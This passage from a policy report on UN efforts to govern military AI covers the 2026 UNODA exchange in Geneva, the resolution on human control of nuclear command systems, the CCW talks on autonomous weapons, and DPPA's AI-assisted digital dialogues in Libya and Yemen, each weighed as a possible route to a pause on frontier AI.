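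Russia had opposed the 2024 resolution too, but it had sent UNODA a detailed reply for the report, and its objections were more specific. It considered "responsible use" a Western concept that international humanitarian law does not recognise and that many states had never accepted. It complained that the draft promoted the Dutch and South Korean summits, which not every state had joined. It also complained that the draft exaggerated the risks of AI, which in Russia's view can make weapons more effective and reduce errors. It did not want campaigners and companies involved in the way the draft proposed.

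Russia also questioned the meeting itself. It argued that states could hold the same discussion in the Disarmament Commission at no extra cost, and that the draft did not explain who would approve the final summary or what status it would have. It feared a repeat of the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons, where, by its account, a limited number of states restated familiar positions. The point about duplication is fair, but the Disarmament Commission works by consensus, so moving the discussion there would also have let Russia block any outcome it disliked.

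Many of the states that voted in favour also had reservations. Mexico, like Russia, disliked the phrase "responsible use", but for nearly the opposite reason. It thought the sponsors had decided in advance what counted as responsible, and that countries already using military AI were setting the terms. It wanted clear language on human control. Egypt wanted the risks to take priority over the opportunities. India supported the resolution but, like the United States, rejected the references to human rights law.

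Iran, which abstained, defended every state's right to develop and use emerging technologies and said that a few countries must not monopolise them. Governments that hold this view might see a pause in frontier training as locking in the current leaders' advantage. Advocates of a pause would need to show them that the leaders would have to stop too, and that poorer countries would keep access to existing systems.

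### Three days in Geneva

UNODA ran the exchange from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Governments and non-governmental organisations took part, and officials and academics briefed them on how armed forces already use AI. One of the most important current examples was the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used that year to help identify targets in Iran. The United States, which could have explained or defended its use of the system, did not attend.

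Many participants argued that AI speeds up combat decisions, leaving less time for human judgement, which makes unintended escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Others were concerned about compliance with the laws of war. Many speakers insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The session on possible responses covered options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not agree on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. They largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, but this did not commit anyone to a position. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments use the following months to think about what the Assembly could do next.

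In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe the UN discussions as a new forum on international norms for military AI. That accurately describes what the discussions achieved. The lack of agreement in June is not in itself a failure, because informal exchanges let delegations test ideas without negotiating a text. But the informality also meant that nothing said in Geneva was binding or obliged states to meet again.

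### Autumn 2026

Resolution 80/58 provided for a single meeting and for UNODA's summary of it, which the office was to submit to the First Committee at its autumn 2026 session. Anything beyond that needed a new decision. It is unclear what the committee then decided on military AI, and whether it created a standing process. (A separate resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.)

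The options were fairly well known by then. An open-ended working group would have given the subject regular meetings and a secretariat. Another round of informal exchanges would have been cheaper and easier to get approved. Using the Disarmament Commission, as Russia preferred, would have avoided creating a new body. Any of these would have given states a forum for discussing military AI, but restricting it would still have required a further agreement.

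The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body in Geneva, set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026. In October it prepared to launch a forum on military AI within that centre. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said the centre had money from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. A related project is to write voluntary guidelines for the companies that build military AI.

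The US government helped to pay for this even though it had voted against a three-day meeting. The most likely explanation is that a research institute cannot give states instructions and its guidelines are voluntary. UNIDIR could do useful technical work for a future agreement, such as defining terms or studying how inspectors might check compliance, and it might bring the major powers together more easily than UNODA can. But member states did not create its forum as a negotiating body, and it cannot become one without their decision.

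### AI in nuclear command and control

In 2025 the First Committee also considered a narrower and more demanding resolution, proposed by Mexico, on the risks of putting AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. These systems detect attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders. The resolution expresses concern that technical problems with AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons, as TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported.

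The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" of these systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also encourages states to study the dangers together and to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures (steps such as exchanging information that make accidents and false alarms less likely).

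The committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The Central African Republic joined them in the Assembly vote. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against.

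France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. Their votes therefore show that governments may accept a restraint as their own policy and still refuse to let the Assembly demand it of them. Campaigners for a moratorium should expect similar behaviour from governments that say they favour slower AI development.

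Critics of the resolution think it asks for too little. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* called it an important step and urged every state to support it, but noted that the wording does not necessarily rule out putting AI into these systems. An air force could use AI to interpret radar data, estimate whether an attack was real and suggest a response, and still comply as long as a person supervised the system and gave the order. That person might have only minutes to decide and no independent way to check the machine's assessment. The Arms Control Association also warns that an enemy could "poison" the system with false data and so provoke a hasty launch.

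Geiss described the same difficulty in October 2026. AI is entering early warning, reconnaissance and information gathering one task at a time, and it is hard to say when humans lose control. A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would avoid that problem, but it would also forbid uses that might reduce false alarms. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check what software a nuclear power had installed.

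### How far could this track carry a moratorium?

The military track has some advantages for anyone who wants UNODA to work on a pause. It has experienced sponsors from two regions and the support of a very large majority. The office has run one meeting on AI that was open to companies and scientists, and could run another. Resolution 79/239 already treats the law as applying from the earliest stages of a military system's life, so development is not wholly excluded. Guterres's warning about civilian AI in military use gives delegations a reason to discuss general-purpose models, because armed forces can adopt the same models that companies sell to the public.

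The main obstacle is that all three resolutions concern military uses of AI. None limits the development of any system, military or civilian. A company that trains a frontier model for sale to the public is not carrying out a military activity, even if a defence ministry later buys access to the model. The Secretary-General's report leaves peaceful uses to other UN discussions, where support is also weaker. EconoTimes reported that the Second Committee's vote on non-military AI in November 2026 was divided, following objections from the United States and the European Union.

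Sponsors could try to widen the military texts, but they would probably lose votes. Resolution 80/58, which called for a meeting, won 167 votes. Resolution 80/23, which made a demand of the nuclear powers on a point several of them already accepted, won 118, without the support of four of the Security Council's five permanent members. Two resolutions are a small sample, and any text on nuclear weapons divides the Assembly. Still, a moratorium on frontier training would demand far more than either resolution, and the United States, which has refused even to discuss military AI under UN auspices, would be among the states with the most to give up.

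A moratorium on a particular military use of AI would be a more realistic aim. The ban on AI in targeting that participants discussed in June could begin as a temporary halt until states agreed on rules for testing and human supervision. A resolution calling for this might win a majority, and UNODA could support the talks without much new expertise. However, the resolution would not be binding, and the Russian and American governments would almost certainly oppose it.

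The track could also help close a gap in proposals for a wider pause. If governments stopped companies from training more powerful models but exempted their own armed forces, developers could continue the same work under defence contracts. An agreement on frontier AI would therefore need a clause on military programmes, and the diplomats UNODA brought together in Geneva know that subject best.

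## What have the talks on autonomous weapons achieved?

Diplomats in Geneva have learned much of what they know about military AI from more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW. These talks are the closest test so far of whether UN disarmament bodies can restrain an AI technology. States have agreed on some general principles and written much of a draft text, but they have not agreed on any new rule that would stop a government from developing or using an autonomous weapon. In November 2026 they extended the talks by two years without promising a binding result.

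### From discussion to drafting

The CCW is a framework treaty that states adopted in 1980. Its restrictions are in its protocols, add-on agreements that each cover one kind of weapon, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. In 2013, the year Heyns called for a moratorium, the parties agreed only to discuss autonomous weapons. They told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

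In 2016, the review conference that the parties hold every five years replaced the informal meetings with the current group of governmental experts, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The group began work in 2017 and reached its clearest agreement in 2019, on 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". No party objected, not even Russia or the United States, so any government can be reminded of principles it accepted. But the principles do not require governments to give up any particular weapon.

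The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several campaign groups pressed the next review conference, in December 2021, to open treaty negotiations. The parties agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). In Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, campaigners condemned the lack of progress, which followed opposition from Russia and the United States, which both invest heavily in these weapons.

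In November 2023 the parties went a little further and asked the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). States could now draft provisions without deciding whether they would be legally binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties wanted it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group finished in September 2026.

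### What the draft covers and what states dispute

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. Bruun and colleagues describe the text as having five parts: a working description of the weapons, the application of the laws of war, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to help states comply, and accountability.

Support has grown for two-tier rules, much like those Guterres proposed in 2023, that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest. Using weapons of the first kind is already illegal, so a ban on use alone would add little, but one that also covered development and sale could add more. The practical effect would depend mostly on which weapons fell into each tier, which states have not settled.

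States have also not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description, since it appears in the group's mandate. Most other states wanted to drop it, because rules limited to lethal weapons might not cover a weapon that injures people or destroys buildings. The ICRC suggested keeping the word but adding that weapons do not fall outside the description merely because they do not kill. Israel and the United States gave this some initial support.

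Governments also disagreed about the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others thought selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the scope too narrow. Bruun and colleagues see national interests behind these technical arguments, since each government has systems it would like to keep out of any future agreement.

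A pause on frontier AI based on a compute threshold would avoid part of this problem, because a number of FLOP is easier to define than autonomy. A pause based on what a model can do would face much the same difficulty.

The most important disagreement is over human control. The chair proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most states accepted it. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that the laws of war already implicitly require such control. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful ways to comply with the law, but that the law does not require them. India and Israel worried that the phrase might not make clear whether the requirement covered a weapon's design, deployment and use alike. That question matters for a moratorium on development, which would have to apply at the design stage.

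The group had little time to resolve all this, with ten days of meetings in 2025 and another ten scheduled for 2026. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 such states. Other governments said that existing law was enough and wanted the group to keep clarifying how it applied.

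The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Løvold calls the report "heavily watered-down" (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

### Large majorities in New York

The General Assembly adopted Austrian-led resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. According to the United Nations record, one delegation complained in the First Committee's 2023 debate that the sponsors intended to move the subject out of the CCW, whose expert group it called "the only and best forum".

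The early resolutions brought some of the discussion to New York. For the Secretary-General's 2024 report, 73 states sent their views, more than twice as many as later did so on military AI. In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of informal consultations, the first meeting on autonomous weapons that member states had mandated at UN headquarters. They could discuss matters that the CCW mostly leaves aside, such as police use of these weapons and the risk of armed groups acquiring them. But most of the states that spoke about the choice of forum preferred the CCW for the time being.

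The 2025 resolution passed the First Committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the 2024 text. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition on the subject, was disappointed that the resolution neither opened negotiations nor provided for another round of consultations.

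In 2026 the sponsors proposed a stronger text, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The First Committee approved it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The rise from 156 to 163 votes may reflect little change in opinion, because attendance varies, and the 2025 resolution gained eight votes between the committee and the full Assembly. But the sponsors do not seem to have lost much support by strengthening the wording.

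The resolutions were recommendations, so governments could go on building autonomous weapons and the CCW's parties did not have to negotiate. Those parties decide under their own rules, and three weeks later two of the five governments that had lost the vote in New York could use those rules in Geneva.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Guterres asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. By autumn 2026, supporters could at best hope to open negotiations before the deadline passed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol ready in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

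The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said the dispute was over the European Union's speaking rights. According to Rauf, the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

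Something similar had happened in 2024, when Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the parties restricted observers, and the meeting went ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Reaching Critical Will reported that delegations agreed to shorten the 2025 annual meeting and skipped the general debate, and that it lasted 31 minutes.

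The United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that the laws of war already govern these weapons, and cited its earlier paper saying that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

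Russia is right that there is no legal vacuum. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians breaks the law, whatever software it runs. But governments that have studied the question for years still disagree about how much human control the law requires, which is a good reason to put the answer in writing. The United States partly accepts this, since the voluntary norms it favors could also clarify the law. Such norms would be easier to agree on than binding rules, though governments could also ignore them more easily.

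A clear majority backed a binding protocol early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, the main parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. One suggested change replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs used in the 2023 mandate. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone there seemed to understand. That evening the talks passed their deadline, and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

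Overnight the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol", and then any statement that the instrument would contain binding provisions. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, no wording that included "negotiate" could have succeeded that night.

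The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The expert group will draft the instrument and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST. A later CCW meeting would have to adopt it. A single government could therefore block a binding outcome when the group decides on the text, when it decides on its recommendation, or at the later meeting.

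The consensus rule treats all 128 parties to the CCW alike, but in practice it favours those that would mind failure least. The expert group's mandate was about to run out, so a conference without a result would have left the supporters of a treaty with no talks. Russia and the United States could have accepted that more easily, since they were content with existing law or voluntary norms. The majority had far more votes but a weaker bargaining position, and it made most of the concessions.

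### Achievement or delay?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs and head of UNODA, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). She acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

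Campaigners disagreed. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, said states had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year. The ICRC, usually more restrained, said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

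The wording gives some support to the favourable reading. The parties asked for a discussion in 2013, for elements of an instrument in 2023 and for the instrument itself in 2026. "Elaborate" is also stronger than "consider and formulate", which was still an option on the Thursday. Nakamitsu also had institutional reasons to be positive, because UNODA serves all the parties, including those that had weakened the text, and will have to support the next two years of talks.

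But the most important question, whether the rules will be binding, is as open as it was in 2023. Ten years passed between the first of those mandates and the second, and armed forces did not wait for diplomats. ABC News cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, reports warnings from humanitarian groups that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. The reported mandate includes no request that governments hold back while the experts draft. For anyone interested in a moratorium, this is a serious omission, because a temporary halt was the obvious way to keep the talks from falling further behind.

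The campaigners' reading is therefore more accurate about restraint. The talks may still prove useful diplomatically if the group produces a text detailed enough for willing states to take to another forum.

### Would a majority do better in the General Assembly?

Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, or hold their own conference outside the UN, as supporters of the landmine treaty did in the 1990s.

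The Assembly has practical advantages. It includes more than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW, and every state has a mission in New York, while some have none in Geneva. Its members could consider human rights, policing and armed groups alongside the laws of war. Above all, they could vote to open negotiations, and the October 2026 resolution had far more support than such a vote would need. A treaty written this way could also be stricter, because negotiators would not have to weaken it for governments that did not intend to join.

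A treaty among willing states might also affect states that don't join. Deen reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned in November that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. If many countries can make or buy them, such a treaty would limit a good part of the future market even without the largest military powers. Its members could refuse to export components or to let the weapons operate from their territory.

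Defenders of the consensus rule can reply that the leading developers would probably stay out, since Russia, the United States and Israel have voted against much weaker texts and China abstained in 2025. These states could still legally keep their weapons, and their rivals might hesitate to give up weapons that a likely enemy kept. A separate process could also give the developers a reason to stop engaging with the CCW, where they have at least accepted the guiding principles.

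This reply assumes that the countries developing these weapons will eventually accept binding limits in Geneva, which the events of November make hard to believe. If they will not, the only alternative to a treaty without them is no treaty, which would restrain less. But if Russia and the United States might accept moderate rules after two more years of drafting, the CCW would be worth the wait, because even weak limits on their forces could matter more than strict limits on countries with few such weapons.

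Support for a treaty is also weaker than the vote in New York suggests. While 163 states voted for negotiations in the CCW, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. The two figures come from bodies with different memberships, and being open to negotiations does not commit a state to signing a treaty. Several governments that like the idea may be unwilling to go ahead without their allies. Rauf expects that any move to another forum will depend on what the CCW produces by 2028 and on whether the majority is willing to leave.

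The case for a treaty adopted by a majority of countries is weaker for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. Many countries can assemble an armed drone that picks its own targets, so a promise not to do so would restrict what they can do. If the General Assembly's majority adopted a pause on frontier training without the United States and China, it would mostly apply to countries that were not training frontier models.

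## What does the peacebuilding department do with AI, and what could it add?

A pause on frontier AI would need the agreement of the United States and China, and getting rival governments to agree is closer to DPPA's usual work than to UNODA's. But so far DPPA has mainly used AI and has not tried to restrain it. No UN body appears to have asked the department to address the risks of advanced AI.

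*The use of AI-powered technologies in the UN's efforts to promote peace* (Weiler, 2024) lists UNODA and UNIDIR under efforts against the military misuse of AI, and DPPA under data analysis and public consultations. The UN's staff college (UNSSC) describes a similar division in its account of three webinars on AI and conflict prevention. It looks to the new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI, a UN forum for governments, to shape how the world governs the technology. The guiding principle for the UN's own peace and security staff is that "AI serves the mandate", so they should adopt it only where it makes their existing work more effective.

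### The Innovation Cell

DPPA's Innovation Cell, launched in January 2020, does much of the department's work with AI. According to UN DPPA, the team trains political affairs officers to use generative AI for analysing conflicts and preparing briefings. It also helps run a yearly course in data analysis and AI, developed with partners such as the Qatar Computing Research Institute. One of its tools, Geoguard, turns satellite data on rainfall, temperature and soil moisture into climate analysis for regions at risk of conflict. Another, Diplomatic Pulse, searches the official press releases of all member states.

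The Cell also runs foresight exercises for UN missions and headquarters, in which staff use computer-assisted methods to look for emerging causes of conflict. DPPA worked with universities in Lebanon and Palestine to build Lisan, a collection of texts in Yemeni, Iraqi, Sudanese and Libyan Arabic, because large technology companies had neglected these dialects.

This work has given DPPA some staff who know AI well as users. But drafting a briefing with a language model does not teach anyone to judge whether a training run is dangerous or whether a company has exceeded a compute threshold.

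### A conversation with a thousand Libyans

DPPA's best-known use of AI is the "digital dialogue", an online consultation that lets one UN official question up to 1,000 people at once. DPPA and the UN envoy's office for Yemen (OSESGY) held the first one in an active mediation on 8 and 9 June 2020, when more than 500 Yemenis spent three hours discussing a ceasefire and peace talks, according to OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*. The UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) soon adopted the method.

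On 17 January 2021 Stephanie Williams, the mission's acting head, asked 1,000 Libyans about politics, security and the economy in an online chat. Most of them lived in the country. A ceasefire had held since October, and a committee of the Libyan Political Dialogue Forum, the UN-backed talks on a transitional government, had just met in Geneva.

The chat ran on Remesh, a commercial platform. Staff from Remesh and the UN explained the method in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023), a 2019 paper that they later reposted. The moderator sends an open question, and participants write answers in their own words. Each participant then votes on a sample of other people's answers, sometimes agreeing or disagreeing with one answer and sometimes choosing between two. The software estimates what share of the whole group would agree with each answer, and the moderator reads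 the results before asking the next question. One round takes a few minutes.

Participants don't have time to vote on hundreds of answers, so the software predicts most of the votes. The 2019 version gives each pair of participant *i* and answer *j* a score, m_ij. The probability that the participant agrees with the answer is σ(m_ij + b_i), where b_i reflects how readily that person agrees in general and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that the participant prefers answer *j* to answer *k* is σ(m_ij − m_ik). To fill in the missing scores, the model assumes that opinions follow a fairly small number of patterns, so people who have voted alike will probably continue to do so. It then averages the probabilities across all participants.

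Bilich and colleagues tested this on about 110 online crowdworkers, with questions about their free time and working conditions. An average question drew 136 answers, so there were about 15,000 possible pairings of a person with an answer. The participants cast about a tenth as many agree-or-disagree votes, roughly 1,500, and chose between two answers almost as many times. With about 15 votes from each person, the model correctly predicted 70–80% of the votes that the researchers had held back. Its estimates of the group's agreement had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

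That margin applies only to the people in the chat, who may not resemble the rest of the country. Bilich and colleagues named unrepresentative participants as one of the main risks. They also estimated that ending one major conflict a week sooner could save 230 lives and $380 million. But they got those figures by dividing worldwide losses by the number of conflicts and weeks, and had no evidence that a digital dialogue shortens a war.

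*ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (UNSMIL, 2021) reports that 76% of participants wanted national elections on 24 December 2021, 69% wanted a single interim executive until then, and all supported the ceasefire. The mission published the results, and Williams took the findings of the dialogues to the negotiating parties and included them in briefings to the Security Council, according to *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025).

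Williams also used the dialogues to answer disinformation. She told Costa (2025), in *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya*, that five took place over five months, mainly with young people. The sessions helped her rebut the claim that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted elections.

The elections never took place. In June 2026 the country was still split between a government in Tripoli and rival authorities in the east, according to Global Issues' *Libya's political process regains momentum, but window for action is narrowing* (2026). The dialogues evidently did not give the mediators enough leverage over the people who could have held the vote, though it would be unfair to blame a consultation tool for the missed elections.

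### What evaluators found

Women made up no more than 15% of participants in each of the five Libyan dialogues, by DPPA's own account in IRCAI's *AI for Peacebuilding*. The project team had to analyse the answers of women and ethnic minorities separately to learn what they thought. The mission's online survey in early 2026 had the same problem. Of the 5,964 Libyans surveyed, 15% were women and 78% had university degrees, according to UNSMIL's *Have Your Say Public Survey Results* (2026).

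These gaps can change a consultation's results. Libyan Express' *UN survey reveals mixed views on Libya's path to elections* reported that in another UN consultation in Libya, support for dissolving the country's institutions and starting a new political dialogue was higher in community meetings than in the online survey.

Two Yemenis who took part in the 2020 dialogue told OSESGY that they valued its anonymity, which let people speak freely. One, the journalist Ahmed Baider, had to keep refreshing the page because of slow internet. The other, Muna Luqman, who founded a humanitarian organisation, could not answer most of the open questions before the next one appeared. A later consultation avoided this time pressure by letting 150 young Yemenis reply over WhatsApp when it suited them, by voice or text. The Finnish peace foundation CMI, not DPPA, ran that consultation, according to Toda Peace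 Institute's *AI Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (2026).

The harshest assessment is Altiok's *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, which is based on interviews with participants from both countries. Its preliminary findings, presented in 2023, were that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, created new privacy concerns and violated the principle of doing no harm. These results are early, but independent criticism deserves some weight because most of the favourable accounts come from people who built or ran the system.

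Wählisch and Kufus, who both used to work at the UN, still see promise in the method but acknowledge its weaknesses. Many such platforms depend on short-term funding. The partnership with Remesh cut the UN's costs, but reliance on a commercial product limits how far peacebuilders can adapt it. Wählisch and Kufus also warn that participants will lose interest if a dialogue has no clear route to a decision.

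The wider evidence is similar. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, drew on more than 600 documents for *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025). The review found promising uses in early warning, public dialogue and crisis mapping. But donors often fund pilots that showcase an innovation and rarely last or grow, according to a summary by the peacebuilder Lena Slachmuijlder in Tech and Social Cohesion's *AI*. The review also found unreliable electricity and internet in conflict zones, tools designed mostly in English, and ethical rules that nobody enforces.

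DPPA's dialogues have lasted longer than a typical pilot. The UN had run more than 60 of them by March 2025, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), and DPPA has adapted the platform for more than 20 settings, according to CMI (2026). DPPA once expected to raise the limit from 1,000 participants to 10,000 within a year, but its website still gives 1,000. Repeated use also doesn't show that the dialogues affect negotiations. Publishing data on failures as well as successes, as IPIE recommended in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI in Peacebuilding* (2025), would help show whether they do.

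In May 2026, *AI and the New Shape of Democratic Power and Peace Processes* (Jankin, Perdomo and colleagues, 2026) still described the use of AI in peacebuilding as "uneven and largely experimental".

### What DPPA could add to talks on a pause

DPPA could probably contribute most through its experience of mediation. Williams mediated Libya's ceasefire in October 2020, and political talks began the following month. A pause in AI development would resemble a ceasefire in that each side would stop something it wanted to continue, on condition that the other side stopped too. But Libya's factions were negotiating within a process that outside powers had endorsed, and no outside power has comparable influence over the United States and China. Both also have vetoes in the Security Council, to which UN envoys report, and they have their own arrangement on AI incidents. DPPA would be more useful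 if direct talks broke down, or if the two had already outlined an agreement and other countries needed to be brought in.

Early warning would be harder to transfer. DPPA's foresight teams and Geoguard work from information that is public or that UN missions can gather. The signs of a dangerous advance in AI would mostly be inside companies, in test results and records of computer use that DPPA has no right to see. DPPA could still follow the politics. Diplomatic Pulse already tracks governments' stated positions, so analysts could use it to notice when a country was losing patience with a pause or preparing to leave one. The Secretary-General could then act before the agreement collapsed.

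The closest precedent for a channel on AI incidents is Yemen's Military Coordination Committee. In April 2026 the UN envoy's office brought the committee's members from Riyadh and Sana'a together in Amman to discuss de-escalation, according to OSESGY's *The Office of the UN Special Envoy concludes meeting on ceasefire* (2026). A similar committee could let rival governments ask each other about a suspicious training run or an AI system that had escaped control, before either side assumed the worst. But while officers on both sides of a front line can usually tell that shelling has taken place, a company may be the only witness to an AI incident, and it may stay silent to protect trade secrets or avoid blame.

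Technology used in ceasefire monitoring would solve a small part of this problem. Jankin and colleagues describe how Hala Systems, a company that has worked in Yemen and Ukraine, puts cryptographic timestamps on monitoring data so that anyone can detect later tampering. Governments could protect incident reports in the same way, although a timestamp cannot show that a report was true when filed.

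DPPA could also prepare discussions in the Security Council, which it already serves as secretariat. Williams's briefings on the Libyan dialogues show how the UN can present evidence from outside the Council to its members, but the Council was already dealing with Libya and had a mission there to report to it. A briefing on frontier AI would depend on outside scientists, and Council members might not agree that the subject belonged on their agenda.

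The Peacebuilding Commission would be an easier place to start, but on a different subject, the harm that AI disinformation can do to countries recovering from war. Williams told Costa that Russian and Middle Eastern networks ran a large online campaign against the UN's mediation in Libya, and generative AI makes such campaigns cheaper. The Commission could reasonably ask DPPA for advice on this. DPPA would more likely recommend rules for online platforms and AI-generated content than a halt to AI training.

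Digital dialogues could also show how people in many countries feel about a pause, and what they would want in return. This might help with governments that see a pause as a way to lock in the leaders' advantage. But if the participants were again mostly educated men with good internet access, opponents could easily dismiss the results.

### Is a pause a political problem first?

The main objection to a role for DPPA is that it has no mandate for arms control or technical work on AI, and can mediate only if the parties consent. The department's budget and structure are also uncertain. Supporters of a role can reply that a pause first requires a political agreement, because methods for counting chips are of little use until leaders decide to allow the counting. Mediators also routinely bring in technical advisers on subjects outside their own expertise, such as disarming fighters or dividing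 powers between regions.

The reply deals fairly well with the missing technical mandate, though political and technical questions are hard to separate. A government will not agree to stop unless it expects to find out if its rival keeps going, so verification specialists would have to be in the talks from the start, and DPPA would need to borrow them from elsewhere.

The reply does not address consent. DPPA cannot mediate for the United States while Washington refuses even to discuss military AI at the UN. If Washington and Beijing both asked for help, even privately, the department could begin without a resolution on AI, because good offices are already part of its job.

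## Do governments want the UN to slow frontier AI?

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have asked the UN for that kind of help, and no government appears to have asked it for a moratorium on frontier AI. Many governments want common tests for AI models and shared reports of accidents, and some would like a new international institution. The United States rejects international control of the technology. Most of the evidence comes from one week in September 2026, when leaders met in New York for the General Assembly and the heads of three AI companies addressed the Security Council.

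### The Security Council's earlier meetings

The Council's 15 members take monthly turns as president, and AI has come up there mainly because certain presidents chose it. The United Kingdom held the first formal meeting on it in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In between, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal meeting on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation.

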